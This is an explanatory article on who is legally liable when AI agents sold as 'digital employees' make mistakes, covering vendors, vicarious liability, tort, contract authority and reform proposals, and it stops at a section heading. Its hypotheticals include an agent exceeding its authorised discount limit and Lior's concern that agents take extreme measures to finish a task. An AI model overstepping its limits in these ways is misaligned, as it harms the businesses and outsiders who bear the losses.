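# Who answers for mistakes made by AI agents sold as digital employees

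## What a digital employee is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking steps itself, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this definition, but it would be if it could also issue refunds. Several companies now sell agents under job titles for businesses to "hire", calling them digital employees, AI employees or AI coworkers. These are sales terms with no legal status. A digital employee has no employment contract or wage, and in law it is software that one company rents from another.

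Digital employees do ordinary office jobs and make ordinary mistakes. An agent can promise a discount that does not exist, refuse a refund the shop owes, pay an invoice twice or write to people who asked not to be contacted. An employer usually answers for such mistakes when a human employee makes them at work. With an agent, several companies may have contributed to the mistake, each can blame another, and the customer may be left with the loss.

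Britain's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications publish joint work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026) defines agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". On that view, an AI assistant that only searches the web is not an agent. An agent uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps. The definition also covers older kinds of algorithm, but the products below run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

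### How vendors sell software as staff

Artisan, a San Francisco company, sells an agent called Ava as an "AI BDR", or business development representative. A BDR is a junior salesperson who finds prospects, writes to them and books meetings for the colleagues who close the deal. In *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*, chief executive Jaspar Carmichael-Jack (2026) describes an agent that does all of this end to end, including replying to objections, in thousands of conversations at once. He writes that companies bring Ava in "as a teammate" and that it does not replace their sales staff. On its product page, however, Artisan tells smaller businesses "You don't need more reps", followed by "You need Ava".

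The price also invites comparison with a human employee. *How much does an AI SDR cost?* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026) estimates that a human in this role costs $120,000 to $200,000 a year, including benefits, software and management, while most AI versions cost roughly $500 to $5,000 a month. These figures come from a seller. They include the cost of human employees starting slowly and leaving early, but not the cost of mistakes by either the human or the AI.

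Fin is a customer support agent from the company of the same name, which until recently called itself Intercom. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a price of $0.99 per "outcome", and $29 a month for each human's seat in the company's own helpdesk software. In *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, its head of pricing told the payments firm Stripe that the company had considered charging per seat for the agent too, but concluded that the value lay in the result. The usual billable result is a "resolution", which means that the customer asked for no further help after Fin's last answer. The company would therefore also charge $0.99 when a customer believes a wrong answer and leaves.

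Finance has the widest range of digital employees. In *Your best finance hire never sleeps*, Payouts offers Isa for paying suppliers, Marcus for chasing debts, Nora for managing cash and Avi as financial controller, from $99 a month. The buyer picks a role, writes rules in plain English, approves the agent's drafts for two weeks in "shadow mode" and then switches to "autopilot". Payouts advertises more than 8,400 actions a month per agent, with 97.2% correct at the first try. At those rates, each agent would get about 235 actions a month wrong at first. On mistakes, the company says that every action is reversible, but it does not say who pays if a reversal fails.

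Paystand, a business payments company, addresses the question more directly. For each of its "digital employees" it lists what the agent "owns" and what the customer's finance department "owns". The Spend Agent, for example, enforces spending policy and posts expenses to the accounts, while finance keeps the policies, the exceptions and the judgment calls. Paystand writes that the agents are "responsible for achieving the outcome" and that people "remain accountable for the outcome". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, but only the second describes something a court could act on.

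### The chain of companies

The deployer is the company that uses an agent in its own business. It usually rents the agent from a vendor, and the agent usually runs on a model trained by a third company, the model developer. Outsiders are customers, suppliers and others who deal with the agent or suffer harm from it and have no contract with the vendor.

Payouts is an example of the full chain from model developer to vendor to deployer. Its agents use Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as their main planner, and smaller models for tasks such as reading invoices. Payouts calls the choice of model "an implementation detail" and handles upgrades itself. The model behind a deployer's digital accounts clerk may therefore change without the deployer having decided on the change.

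In other chains, one firm is both vendor and model developer. Fin, for example, runs on Apex, its company's own model. Salesforce, which sells competing agents, agreed in June to buy that company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). OpenAI, a model developer, now also offers a platform called Frontier on which businesses "hire AI coworkers", each with its own identity and permissions, and it sends engineers to work alongside customers' teams (OpenAI, 2026). Because Frontier also accepts agents that the customer built or bought elsewhere, OpenAI can be both model developer and vendor for one agent on the platform and only the host for another. A claimant therefore has to find out what each firm did for the particular agent involved.

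The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments among the model's suppliers, the system's suppliers and those who deploy the system.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Fin describes a nearly identical case in its guide to "Procedures", the written instructions a deployer gives the agent, much as it would "onboard a new teammate".

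The customer controls the first message, which may be vague, mistaken or a lie. It may also come from someone else. Intercom, as the company still calls itself in its help pages, warns there that without authentication a malicious visitor could trigger actions in the deployer's systems. The deployer has to turn authentication on, and must add its own check, such as a one-time passcode, for email and other outside channels.

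The model then receives the message together with the shop's instructions and help articles, and must recognise a refund request, but it does not always act on one. Intercom's *Troubleshooting Fin Procedures* describes the agent replying from a help article when it should have started the refund procedure, even though the customer's intent was clear. The customer then gets general advice about returns and no refund. The deployer can reduce this risk through settings, but the vendor designed the mechanism that chooses between the two.

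Next, Fin asks for the order number and fetches the order from Shopify, the shop's sales software, through a "data connector", a link that lets the agent read and change records in other programs. The model may make up a number that belongs to another customer. Intercom rates this risk as low, "while not zero", and advises deployers to check access rights on their own servers. The shop's data may also be wrong, and Intercom does not validate it. If the lookup fails, Fin does not retry on its own, and unless the deployer has written an instruction for that event, the agent may stop or give an answer with no basis in the shop's configuration.

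Once the agent has the order, its decision has two parts, which can fail in different ways. Ordinary program code checks whether the lamp is still inside the return window, say thirty days. Code gives the same result every time, so if somebody at the shop typed fourteen instead, the agent will wrongly refuse every customer in the third and fourth weeks, an error the model did not cause. Assessing the damage takes judgment. Fin asks the customer to describe or photograph the lamp, and an image-reading function can evaluate the picture. A wrong judgment is partly due to whoever trained the model and partly to the vendor that built the function, but the shop also chose to rely on the function instead of sending the photograph to a person.

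If the agent accepts the damage claim and the sum is below a limit set by the deployer ($100 in Fin's example), it issues the refund through Stripe without asking anyone. Above the limit, it collects the facts and passes the case to a human. The limit caps the loss on each refund but not the number of wrong refunds the agent can issue before somebody notices. Fin then tells the customer the outcome and when to expect the money, and an error in that message can mislead the customer even if the payment was right.

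That leaves the log, whose contents depend on the product. Payouts promises a record of each prompt, tool use and result. Fin's *Using data connector outputs in Procedures* explains that the order data the agent fetches is only temporary context and isn't saved to the customer's or the conversation's record unless the deployer sets that up. A shop that skipped this step may find months later that its record shows the agent refused a refund but not which data the refusal was based on.

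Claims tend to start with the deployer mainly because it controls a setting at nearly every point in this story. But the vendor decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, and neither the shop nor its customer can see why the model interpreted a photograph as it did.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much of this an agent does alone varies by product. The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels, and the table's right-hand column matches products to those levels based on their vendors' own descriptions.

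| Level | What the software does | Present product |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reacts to one request, with no memory, initiative or outside action | A program that summarises a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes the next move, which a person carries out | Paystand's Collections Agent, which drafts messages for a person to review |
| Operator | Completes a bounded piece of work once a person authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Fin's refund procedure; Payouts' Isa on autopilot |
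| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions | Ava, in part |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | None of the products described here |

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the two highest levels still largely theoretical. Ava 2.0, released two months later, seems to challenge that assessment in part, although selling by email is still a narrow job. It watches for events such as a company's new funding, enrols matching prospects in a campaign and shifts its effort towards the messages that work, without needing a new instruction each time.

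Vendors' adjectives are a poor guide to a product's level on the scale. Pilot (2026), a bookkeeping company, announced a "fully autonomous" AI Accountant that keeps a client's books from first set-up to monthly close with "zero human intervention". Because bookkeeping is a bounded task, the product looks more like an operator that nobody watches than an agent at the top of the scale. That may be riskier when a wrong entry carries over from month to month.

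The level also depends partly on a setting. Isa is an assistant during its two weeks in shadow mode and an operator the day after. Artisan suggests that customers start with approvals on and give Ava more autonomy as results come in. In both cases, someone at the deployer decides on a particular date to stop checking the agent's work.

### Why a person or company must answer

None of the five levels makes the software a legal person. A legal person can own property, owe money, sue and be sued. Human beings qualify, and statutes give companies the same status. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body whose statements do not bind the courts, started its January 2026 draft statement on AI harms from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. An AI system therefore cannot itself be liable, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. American and EU law do not treat software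 as a person either. The practical reason is that a judgment against software like Isa, which can pay out of its deployer's account but owns nothing, would be worth nothing to the person who won it.

The law therefore needs a step called attribution, which treats what the software did as the act of a person or company. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the Competition and Markets Authority takes the view that, under British consumer protection law, a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if somebody else designed or supplied the agent. This guidance does not settle when a customer can claim compensation in court. The Taskforce expects existing principles of contract and tort to govern most such claims, according to the summary of its final statement in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

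A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. Whoever breaks a promise in it owes the other side compensation, usually even if they were not careless. The lamp's buyer has a contract with the shop, and the shop has one with the vendor. The buyer can generally enforce only the contract with the shop.

Tort law covers civil wrongs where the duty comes from the law rather than from a contract. In negligence, the most common tort, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. In principle, this lets the buyer sue the vendor or the model developer, not only the shop.

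In practice, a negligence claim often fails because the loss is purely economic, meaning that it does not follow from injury or damaged property. Courts in England and in many American states seldom award damages for such losses in negligence, though they make exceptions, for instance where a professional adviser took on responsibility for a client's affairs. The agent cost the buyer $60 without breaking the lamp, and most mistakes by agents that sell, answer customers and keep accounts also cause purely economic loss.

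Agency law lets one person, the agent, make deals that bind another, the principal. For example, a shop assistant who sells a coat binds the shop. The term "AI agent" causes confusion because it comes from computing and does not refer to a person who could hold this legal role.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's wrong, even if the one who pays was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, the employer owes compensation even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver properly. The phrase "digital employee" brings this doctrine to mind more readily than the others, and the doctrine requires a wrong committed by another person.

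## Why an employer's liability for staff does not simply extend to an AI agent

American lawyers call an employer's vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The usual wording is in the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Institute's Restatements summarise American common law, which judges develop case by case. Courts are not bound by them but often adopt them. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted the section on employees in 2012, according to a proposed jury instruction from the State Bar of Arizona.

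### What the injured person must prove

Under section 2.04, an employer answers for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. A claimant therefore has to prove an employment relationship, a tort by the employee and a link between the tort and the job.

Employment is a special case of legal agency. Under Section 1.01, agency exists when two people agree that one will act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under Section 7.07, a legal agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. Profiting from someone's work is not enough to create either relationship. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott gives the example of a company that paid $8,000 to sponsor a website. The site's operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings, and she sued. All the judges agreed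 that the sponsor was not vicariously liable, because its contract gave it no right to control what the operator published.

English law extends an employer's liability to relationships "akin to" employment, but not to people in business for themselves. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not liable for alleged sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who carried out its medical examinations.

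The employee must also have committed a tort. A delivery driver who takes reasonable care but still hits a cyclist has not been negligent, so the employer is not vicariously liable. If the driver was negligent, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the employer, though the employer is more likely to have money or insurance.

Section 7.07 covers employees who are doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. It excludes "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Geistfeld (2024) calls this the motive test and finds that victims of sexual assault by employees almost always lose under it, even where the job created the opportunity. English courts look instead for a close connection between the wrong and what the employee had authority to do. The supermarket chain Morrisons was liable when a petrol station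 attendant assaulted a customer (2016), but not when an employee with a grudge leaked payroll data on almost 100,000 colleagues to harm the company (2020).

### Why employers pay without fault

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) draws on the political theorist Harold Laski, who argued in 1916 that a master free to be careless of his servants' torts would escape "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life". An employer that pays for accidents has a reason to train and supervise its staff. It can also insure against accidents and spread the cost over its prices, whereas an injured passer-by bears it alone. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* relies on a simpler idea, that people who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences of that choice.

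The UK Supreme Court gave similar reasons in a 2012 case about a Catholic teaching order. An employer is more likely than the employee to have the means to pay, it created the risk by hiring, and it has some control over the employee. Four years later the court played down the employer's means, saying that wealth alone is no ground for liability.

Nearly all of this applies to a shop that puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. The shop takes the savings, decides what the agent may do and can buy insurance, while the software cannot pay anyone. The shop's control over the agent is more doubtful. It can probably enforce a $100 refund limit more reliably on software than on a human assistant, but it cannot count on the agent to explain accurately why it misjudged a photograph. If only the rule's purposes mattered, the rule would probably cover AI agents.

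### A tool cannot commit a tort

An employer's liability for staff requires a second person, the employee. DeMott, a law professor at Duke University who led the drafting of the third Restatement, considered whether a program could fill that role in about 2006, when an "electronic agent" was a program that made transactions within fixed instructions. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program is none of these, so it can be neither principal nor agent. DeMott calls it the instrument of whoever uses it, comparable to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, likewise describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool.

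This has one disadvantage and one advantage for a deployer. An employer can escape liability by showing that the employee was on a "frolic", a private detour from the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if it does something that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. A deployer therefore cannot plead that its agent acted on its own, and a California statute now bars AI developers and users from raising the agent's autonomy as a defence. The advantage is that tools do not commit torts, so someone whose tool injures a stranger is usually liable only if they were careless themselves, or if a special rule, such as the one for dangerous activities, makes them liable regardless.

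DeMott wrote about far simpler software than today's agents, which interpret vague requests and choose their own steps. But her argument depends on the program's legal status, which greater ability does not change by itself.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce came to the same conclusion twenty years later in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. It published the final version on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an initiative of LawTech UK with support from the Ministry of Justice (Fountain Court Chambers, 2026, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*). Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Six barristers drafted the statement with help from a wider expert group.

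The statement does not bind courts, because the Taskforce had no dispute to decide. Courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, however, and Mishcon de Reya expects this one to be persuasive too. The statement sets out how existing principles apply to harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not cover data protection, competition law or the formation of contracts by AI. Whittaker, a member of the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement is not a treatise, legal advice or a proposal for reform.

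The Taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. Because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable, the Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does.

The main obstacle is the requirement that the worker be itself liable, but English law has not always insisted on it. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband's carelessness at work injured his wife, who had the same employer. Spouses could not then sue each other for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal still held the employer liable. One of the judges, Lord Denning, treated the employer's liability as its own rather than as derived from the employee's. If a court revived that view, a claimant could argue that the agent's acts should be attributed directly to the deployer. The argument would still be difficult, because the husband, unlike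 an AI agent, was a person who could owe his wife a duty of care, and later courts have mostly treated the employee's own tort as essential.

### Careless employees and duties that stay with the company

The Taskforce makes two qualifications. First, an employer remains vicariously liable when a human employee commits a wrong while using AI. If someone at the shop carelessly gives an agent access to the wrong customers' records, the shop is liable for that person's mistake. Claimants will therefore look for a careless employee who worked with the agent, and a company that removes people from a process removes this source of liability. Second, the company may still be liable for negligent supervision, meaning its own failure to oversee the system properly.

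The other qualification concerns non-delegable duties, which a company can pay someone else to carry out but for which it remains liable if the work goes wrong. Mishcon de Reya gives the examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce considers that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool bought from another company, even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 statute.

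A non-delegable duty of care comes close to vicarious liability without requiring a human operator, but it protects few of the people who deal with digital employees. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), was about a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court limited such duties mainly to people who are vulnerable or dependent and in the defendant's care, which a shop's customers rarely are. The deployer's own workers have a better claim, for instance if an agent that schedules maintenance sends an electrician to a live circuit. *Woodland* also required negligence by the contractor, so it is uncertain whether the duty covers an error for which no developer or other human was to blame.

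Employer liability varies across continental Europe. A German employer can escape liability for a worker's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully, so even when the worker is human, a claimant there cannot always recover from the employer as they could under English or American law. France makes employers liable without fault, and separately makes the keeper of a thing liable for damage the thing causes. The second rule would suit an AI agent, which has no legal personality, but French lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later dropped, would have made fault and causation easier to prove but would not have made deployers liable as employers are.

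### A careful company and an error nobody foresaw

Suppose a property management company uses an AI agent to take repair requests at night, instruct plumbers and operate a building's remote-controlled valves. The company tested the agent for two months, limited what it could do and had staff check its work every morning. One night a tenant reports having no hot water. The agent overlooks a plumber's note that a pipe is still open and turns the supply back on. Water runs into the bookshop next door and destroys $40,000 of stock. The bookshop has no contract with the company, the agent's vendor or the model developer. No test had produced this kind of error, and nobody in the trade had heard of one.

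If a human night clerk had carelessly missed the note, the property manager would have to compensate the bookshop, even though it had hired and trained the clerk well, because the clerk was negligent during assigned work. With the AI agent, a vicarious liability claim fails because no person committed a tort. A claim that the property manager was itself negligent also fails, because it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the error. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Freshfields, 2026) quotes the Taskforce's description of this result, that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

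| Who turned on the water | Fault | Who bears the $40,000 | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | Clerk careless, company careful | Property manager | Vicarious liability |
| Human clerk | Nobody careless | Bookshop | No tort |
| AI agent | An employee carelessly gave it the wrong instructions | Property manager | Vicarious liability for the employee |
| AI agent | Company skipped its tests, and tests would have exposed the error | Property manager | Negligence |
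| AI agent | Nobody careless, error unforeseeable | Bookshop | No tort |

An employer is liable to the public only for accidents at work that amount to a tort. The gap in liability between human staff and AI agents therefore consists of errors that would be careless if a human made them but cannot be careless when software makes them, and that happen even though the people around the software do their jobs properly.

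The size of the gap depends partly on how courts define an unforeseeable error. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Almost any deployer of a language model should foresee an error described as "overlooks a note in the file", but perhaps not one described as "reopens a valve during a repair". The Taskforce was discussing causation, meaning whether the agent's act breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, so the claimant would still have to show that somebody was careless.

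The law firms also stress different parts of the statement. Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further.

The gap matters less for many office mistakes than it does in the flood example. If the agent had only sent the bookshop the wrong date for building work and cost it a day's sales, the loss would be purely economic, and a claim over a human clerk's careless message would probably fail too. Customers can often rely on their contract instead. The people most exposed are outsiders who have no contract and suffer a loss that tort law recognises, such as property damage, injury or a ruined reputation.

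### What happens when nobody has to pay

Alan Sykes argued in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that it makes little difference whether the law holds the employee or the employer liable if employees can pay for the harm they cause and bargain easily with their employers. An employee exposed to lawsuits would demand higher wages or a promise of cover, so the business would bear the cost in the end. The choice matters when the employee cannot pay. The business then escapes part of the cost of its own activity, so it expands the activity too far and spends too little on preventing accidents. Vicarious liability corrects this, but an employee who expects the employer to pay may take less care.

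An AI agent is an extreme case of Sykes's problem, because it has no money at all and no wage to bargain over. But the drawback of his solution disappears, because the agent has no fear of being sued that making the deployer pay could weaken.

Suppose the night clerk costs $60,000 a year and carelessly causes an average of $5,000 of damage to neighbours, which the employer must pay for. The agent costs $10,000 a year but causes $60,000 of damage even with every reasonable precaution. If the company is liable for the agent's damage only when the company is negligent, it pays $65,000 for the clerk or $10,000 for the agent, so it switches to the agent. The total cost then rises from $65,000 to $70,000, and the neighbours pay most of it. A company that had to pay for the agent's errors would keep the clerk.

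If the agent caused only $20,000 of damage, the total cost would be $30,000, and replacing the clerk would make sense under either rule. The rules would then differ in fairness, because under negligence the company would save $55,000 while its neighbours lost $20,000. A court might also find that choosing the worse of the two agents was itself careless, which would narrow the gap. But courts in negligence cases mostly examine how carefully the defendant did something, and seldom whether the defendant should have done it at all.

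Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about defendants who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $15,000 who might cause $40,000 of harm has only $15,000 to lose, and so tends to take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and buy too little insurance. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof" for this reason. Deployers can be judgment-proof too. A one-person business can rent several digital employees for a few hundred dollars a month and deal with as many strangers as a firm with a payroll used to. If its agents harm a bookshop and it cannot afford to compensate the shop, making it fully liable would not help the shop.

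### Proposals to close the gap

Lior proposes treating the AI system as a servant and whoever controls it as the principal, who would be liable even without fault. She considers two ways of identifying the principal. Israel's agency statute emphasises the task, which suggests asking who sent the agent to do it. The American Restatement emphasises control, which suggests asking who was best able to monitor and guide the agent. Lior prefers control because an AI system is acting as an agent the whole time it is switched on. It therefore has no personal motives that could take it outside the scope of its job, and the likelier danger is "excessive loyalty", where it takes extreme measures to finish a task.

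One of Lior's examples is a security robot that runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. The shopping centre is the principal because it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too. Each would be liable for the whole loss, so the family could collect from whichever had the money. Lior's proposal therefore handles both economic problems well. It makes the business that benefits liable, and it often adds a second defendant that may be able to pay if the first cannot.

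Lior admits that there is "something inherently false" about comparing AI systems to servants, and that a plain rule of strict liability (liability without fault) would reach the same result more directly. The Restatement's definition of agency also requires the agent's consent, which she considers unnecessary for software. A more practical weakness is that she declines to name the principal, the party who would be liable, in advance. She wants courts to weigh involvement, supervision and monitoring in each case, and expects this to cost less than a negligence trial because there are few candidates. But today's deployers, vendors and model developers could spend much of a lawsuit arguing about who controlled what, which liability without fault is supposed to avoid.

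The analogy also doesn't settle which of an AI agent's errors would count as wrongs. An employer pays only when the employee has committed a tort. If a deployer had to pay for every harm its agent caused, it would face a stricter rule for software than for people. If it had to pay only for errors that would be careless in a human, courts would need a standard of care for software that reads a thousand messages a minute but may still miss a note any clerk would have seen.

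In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, who teaches business law, and Riedl, who teaches computer science, reject the analogy between employees and AI agents. They point out that agency law disciplines people through consent, authority, the duty of loyalty and the fear of losing money, and that software can neither consent nor care about a penalty. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and have engineers build the safeguards. One safeguard is the API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. An agent told to buy blueberries for at most $4 a pint can't buy any unless the shop's system accepts the order. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to avoid conflicts of interest and to explain their actions, so that users can stop or reverse mistakes.

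Such controls would probably prevent many accidents, and the property manager's valves should have had one. But they mainly protect the parties to a transaction, and the bookshop was not a party to any. The controls also do not determine who pays when they fail. A company that does not expect to pay for outsiders' losses has less reason to buy controls that protect outsiders, so the proposal works better alongside a liability rule than in place of one.

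Economists study how an employer can get good work from someone who knows more about the job, and their standard answers are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that all three may fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and work at great speed and scale. In his hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which methods it may use, when it should ask permission or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, with liability as one of its principles.

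If Kolt is right, one of the old reasons for vicarious liability, that the employer can watch and correct its staff, is weaker for AI agents. Desai and Riedl reply that software is in some ways easier to monitor, since a developer can make it report what it does and it has little room to do otherwise. They also object that Kolt concentrates on harm to the agent's user and says little about third parties. Both sides have a point on monitoring, since a log can show that the agent opened the valve but not why it ignored the note. Even a company that cannot improve its agent can decide where to use it, so making the company pay for accidents would still influence that decision.

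In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that tort law should be adjusted rather than replaced. He considers AI economically much like other products, and thinks the hard problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people other than those who would be liable. He distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent, such as the buyer of a self-driving car, from people exposed to one without a choice, such as a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved. Among other adjustments, he proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American product law holds producers liable without proof of carelessness.

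His point about benefits is the best economic argument against strict liability for every deployer, because a company that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might give up a useful agent. The argument is weaker for the property manager, which saved the clerk's salary. Under Herbosch's change to product law, the bookshop would still have to prove that poor training data caused the mistake, which would be expensive for a $40,000 claim.

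Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), as cited by Desai and Riedl, argues that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon and that the law should then treat such software as it treats humans. An agent that could own money and be held liable for its own torts would supply the missing wrongdoer. But a claimant would first have to identify the agent, so somebody would have to keep a record that ties each action to one particular agent, even after its operator has copied it, updated its model or deleted it.

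An agent with legal personhood would also need money to pay claims. If the property manager could give its agent $1,000 and direct claimants to it, the agent would work like an underfunded subsidiary and worsen Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Desai and Riedl warn that legal personhood could bring liability shields and erode accountability. If the deployer instead remained vicariously liable, the ordinary rule for employers would apply in full, because the agent could now commit a tort. But a legislature could get the same result by making deployers liable by statute, without creating a new kind of legal person.

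### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law for AI, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also argues that liability law works better than new rules. In October, however, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

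Lawsuits work as a remedy only if injured people have somebody they can sue successfully. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Bessent's remark is also about the creators of AI, but under current law it is often unclear whether the model's developer or the business using the model is liable.

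Two proposals in Congress would change developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a claimant would still have to prove a kind of carelessness. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Congress had enacted neither as of 10 October 2026. Trahan's draft might help the bookshop if it could show that the model caused the flood. As Stanciuc describes them, neither proposal would make a deployer answer for its AI agent as it does for an employee.

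## When a deal made by an AI agent binds the company

A buyer who has made a deal with a company is in a stronger position than the flooded bookshop, because a contract claim usually requires proof only of a broken promise. If an AI agent made the promise, the dispute is about whether the law treats that promise as the company's.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent to answer enquiries and quote prices. The agent's instructions allow discounts of up to 10%. A café owner asks for 50 chairs, which list at $200 each, and the agent offers them at 40% off. The owner accepts and the agent confirms the order for $6,000. The next morning a sales manager sees it and refuses to ship the chairs for less than $9,000, the price at 10% off.

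### Tool or agent

A court could attribute the offer to the wholesaler by treating the software as the wholesaler's tool. The message would then be the wholesaler's own, like a letter from its printer, and the court would have no reason to ask what authority the software had. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act follows this approach. Under it, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

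The alternative is to treat the software like a human sales representative and ask what authority it had. Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do, and whatever that implies. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, suggests that a company's commands and settings could show an AI agent's express authority, and that implied authority might arise where the company has repeatedly let the agent do something. The wholesaler's agent had no actual authority to give 40% off, unless the manager had been letting discounts of that size through for months.

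Apparent authority depends on what the buyer could see. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer, in *Agency reimagined* (2026), notes that internal limits on an agent's authority are irrelevant unless the company tells the outsider about them. The wholesaler put the agent on its website to quote prices, so buyers could reasonably assume it was allowed to set them, and the café owner had no way of knowing about the 10% limit.

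Strictly speaking, software can't be a legal agent, for the reasons DeMott gives. Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects American courts to apply the categories of agency law to AI agents, and calls the question of responsibility unsettled. The two approaches usually give the same answer when the AI agent follows its instructions, but can give different answers when it exceeds them.

| What the sales agent does | If it is the wholesaler's tool | If agency law applies |
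|---|---|---|
| Offers 40% off against a private 10% limit | The offer is the wholesaler's | The offer binds if the wholesaler's conduct made the agent's power to set prices look real |
| Offers 40% off although the price list reserves anything above 10% for a manager | The offer is the wholesaler's, but the buyer has reason to suspect a mistake | No apparent authority above 10% |
| Also assures the buyer that a manager has approved the 40% | The assurance is the wholesaler's own statement | The assurance does not count, because apparent authority must come from the principal's conduct |
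| Offers to sell the wholesaler's warehouse | The wholesaler has to rely on mistake | No apparent authority, because sales agents do not sell the premises |

The approaches also differ in what each side must prove. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the café owner only has to show that the message came from the wholesaler's system, and the wholesaler then needs a reason to get out of the deal. Under agency law, the owner must also show that the wholesaler's own conduct justified trusting the agent. Even if the agent had no authority, the wholesaler can adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it ships the chairs and keeps the $6,000 while knowing about the discount, it has probably ratified the deal.

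A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agent authorized to spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150 and owes the principal the extra $50. The wholesaler can't recover $3,000 from its software, so it bears the loss unless its contract shifts it to the vendor.

### What the statutes settle

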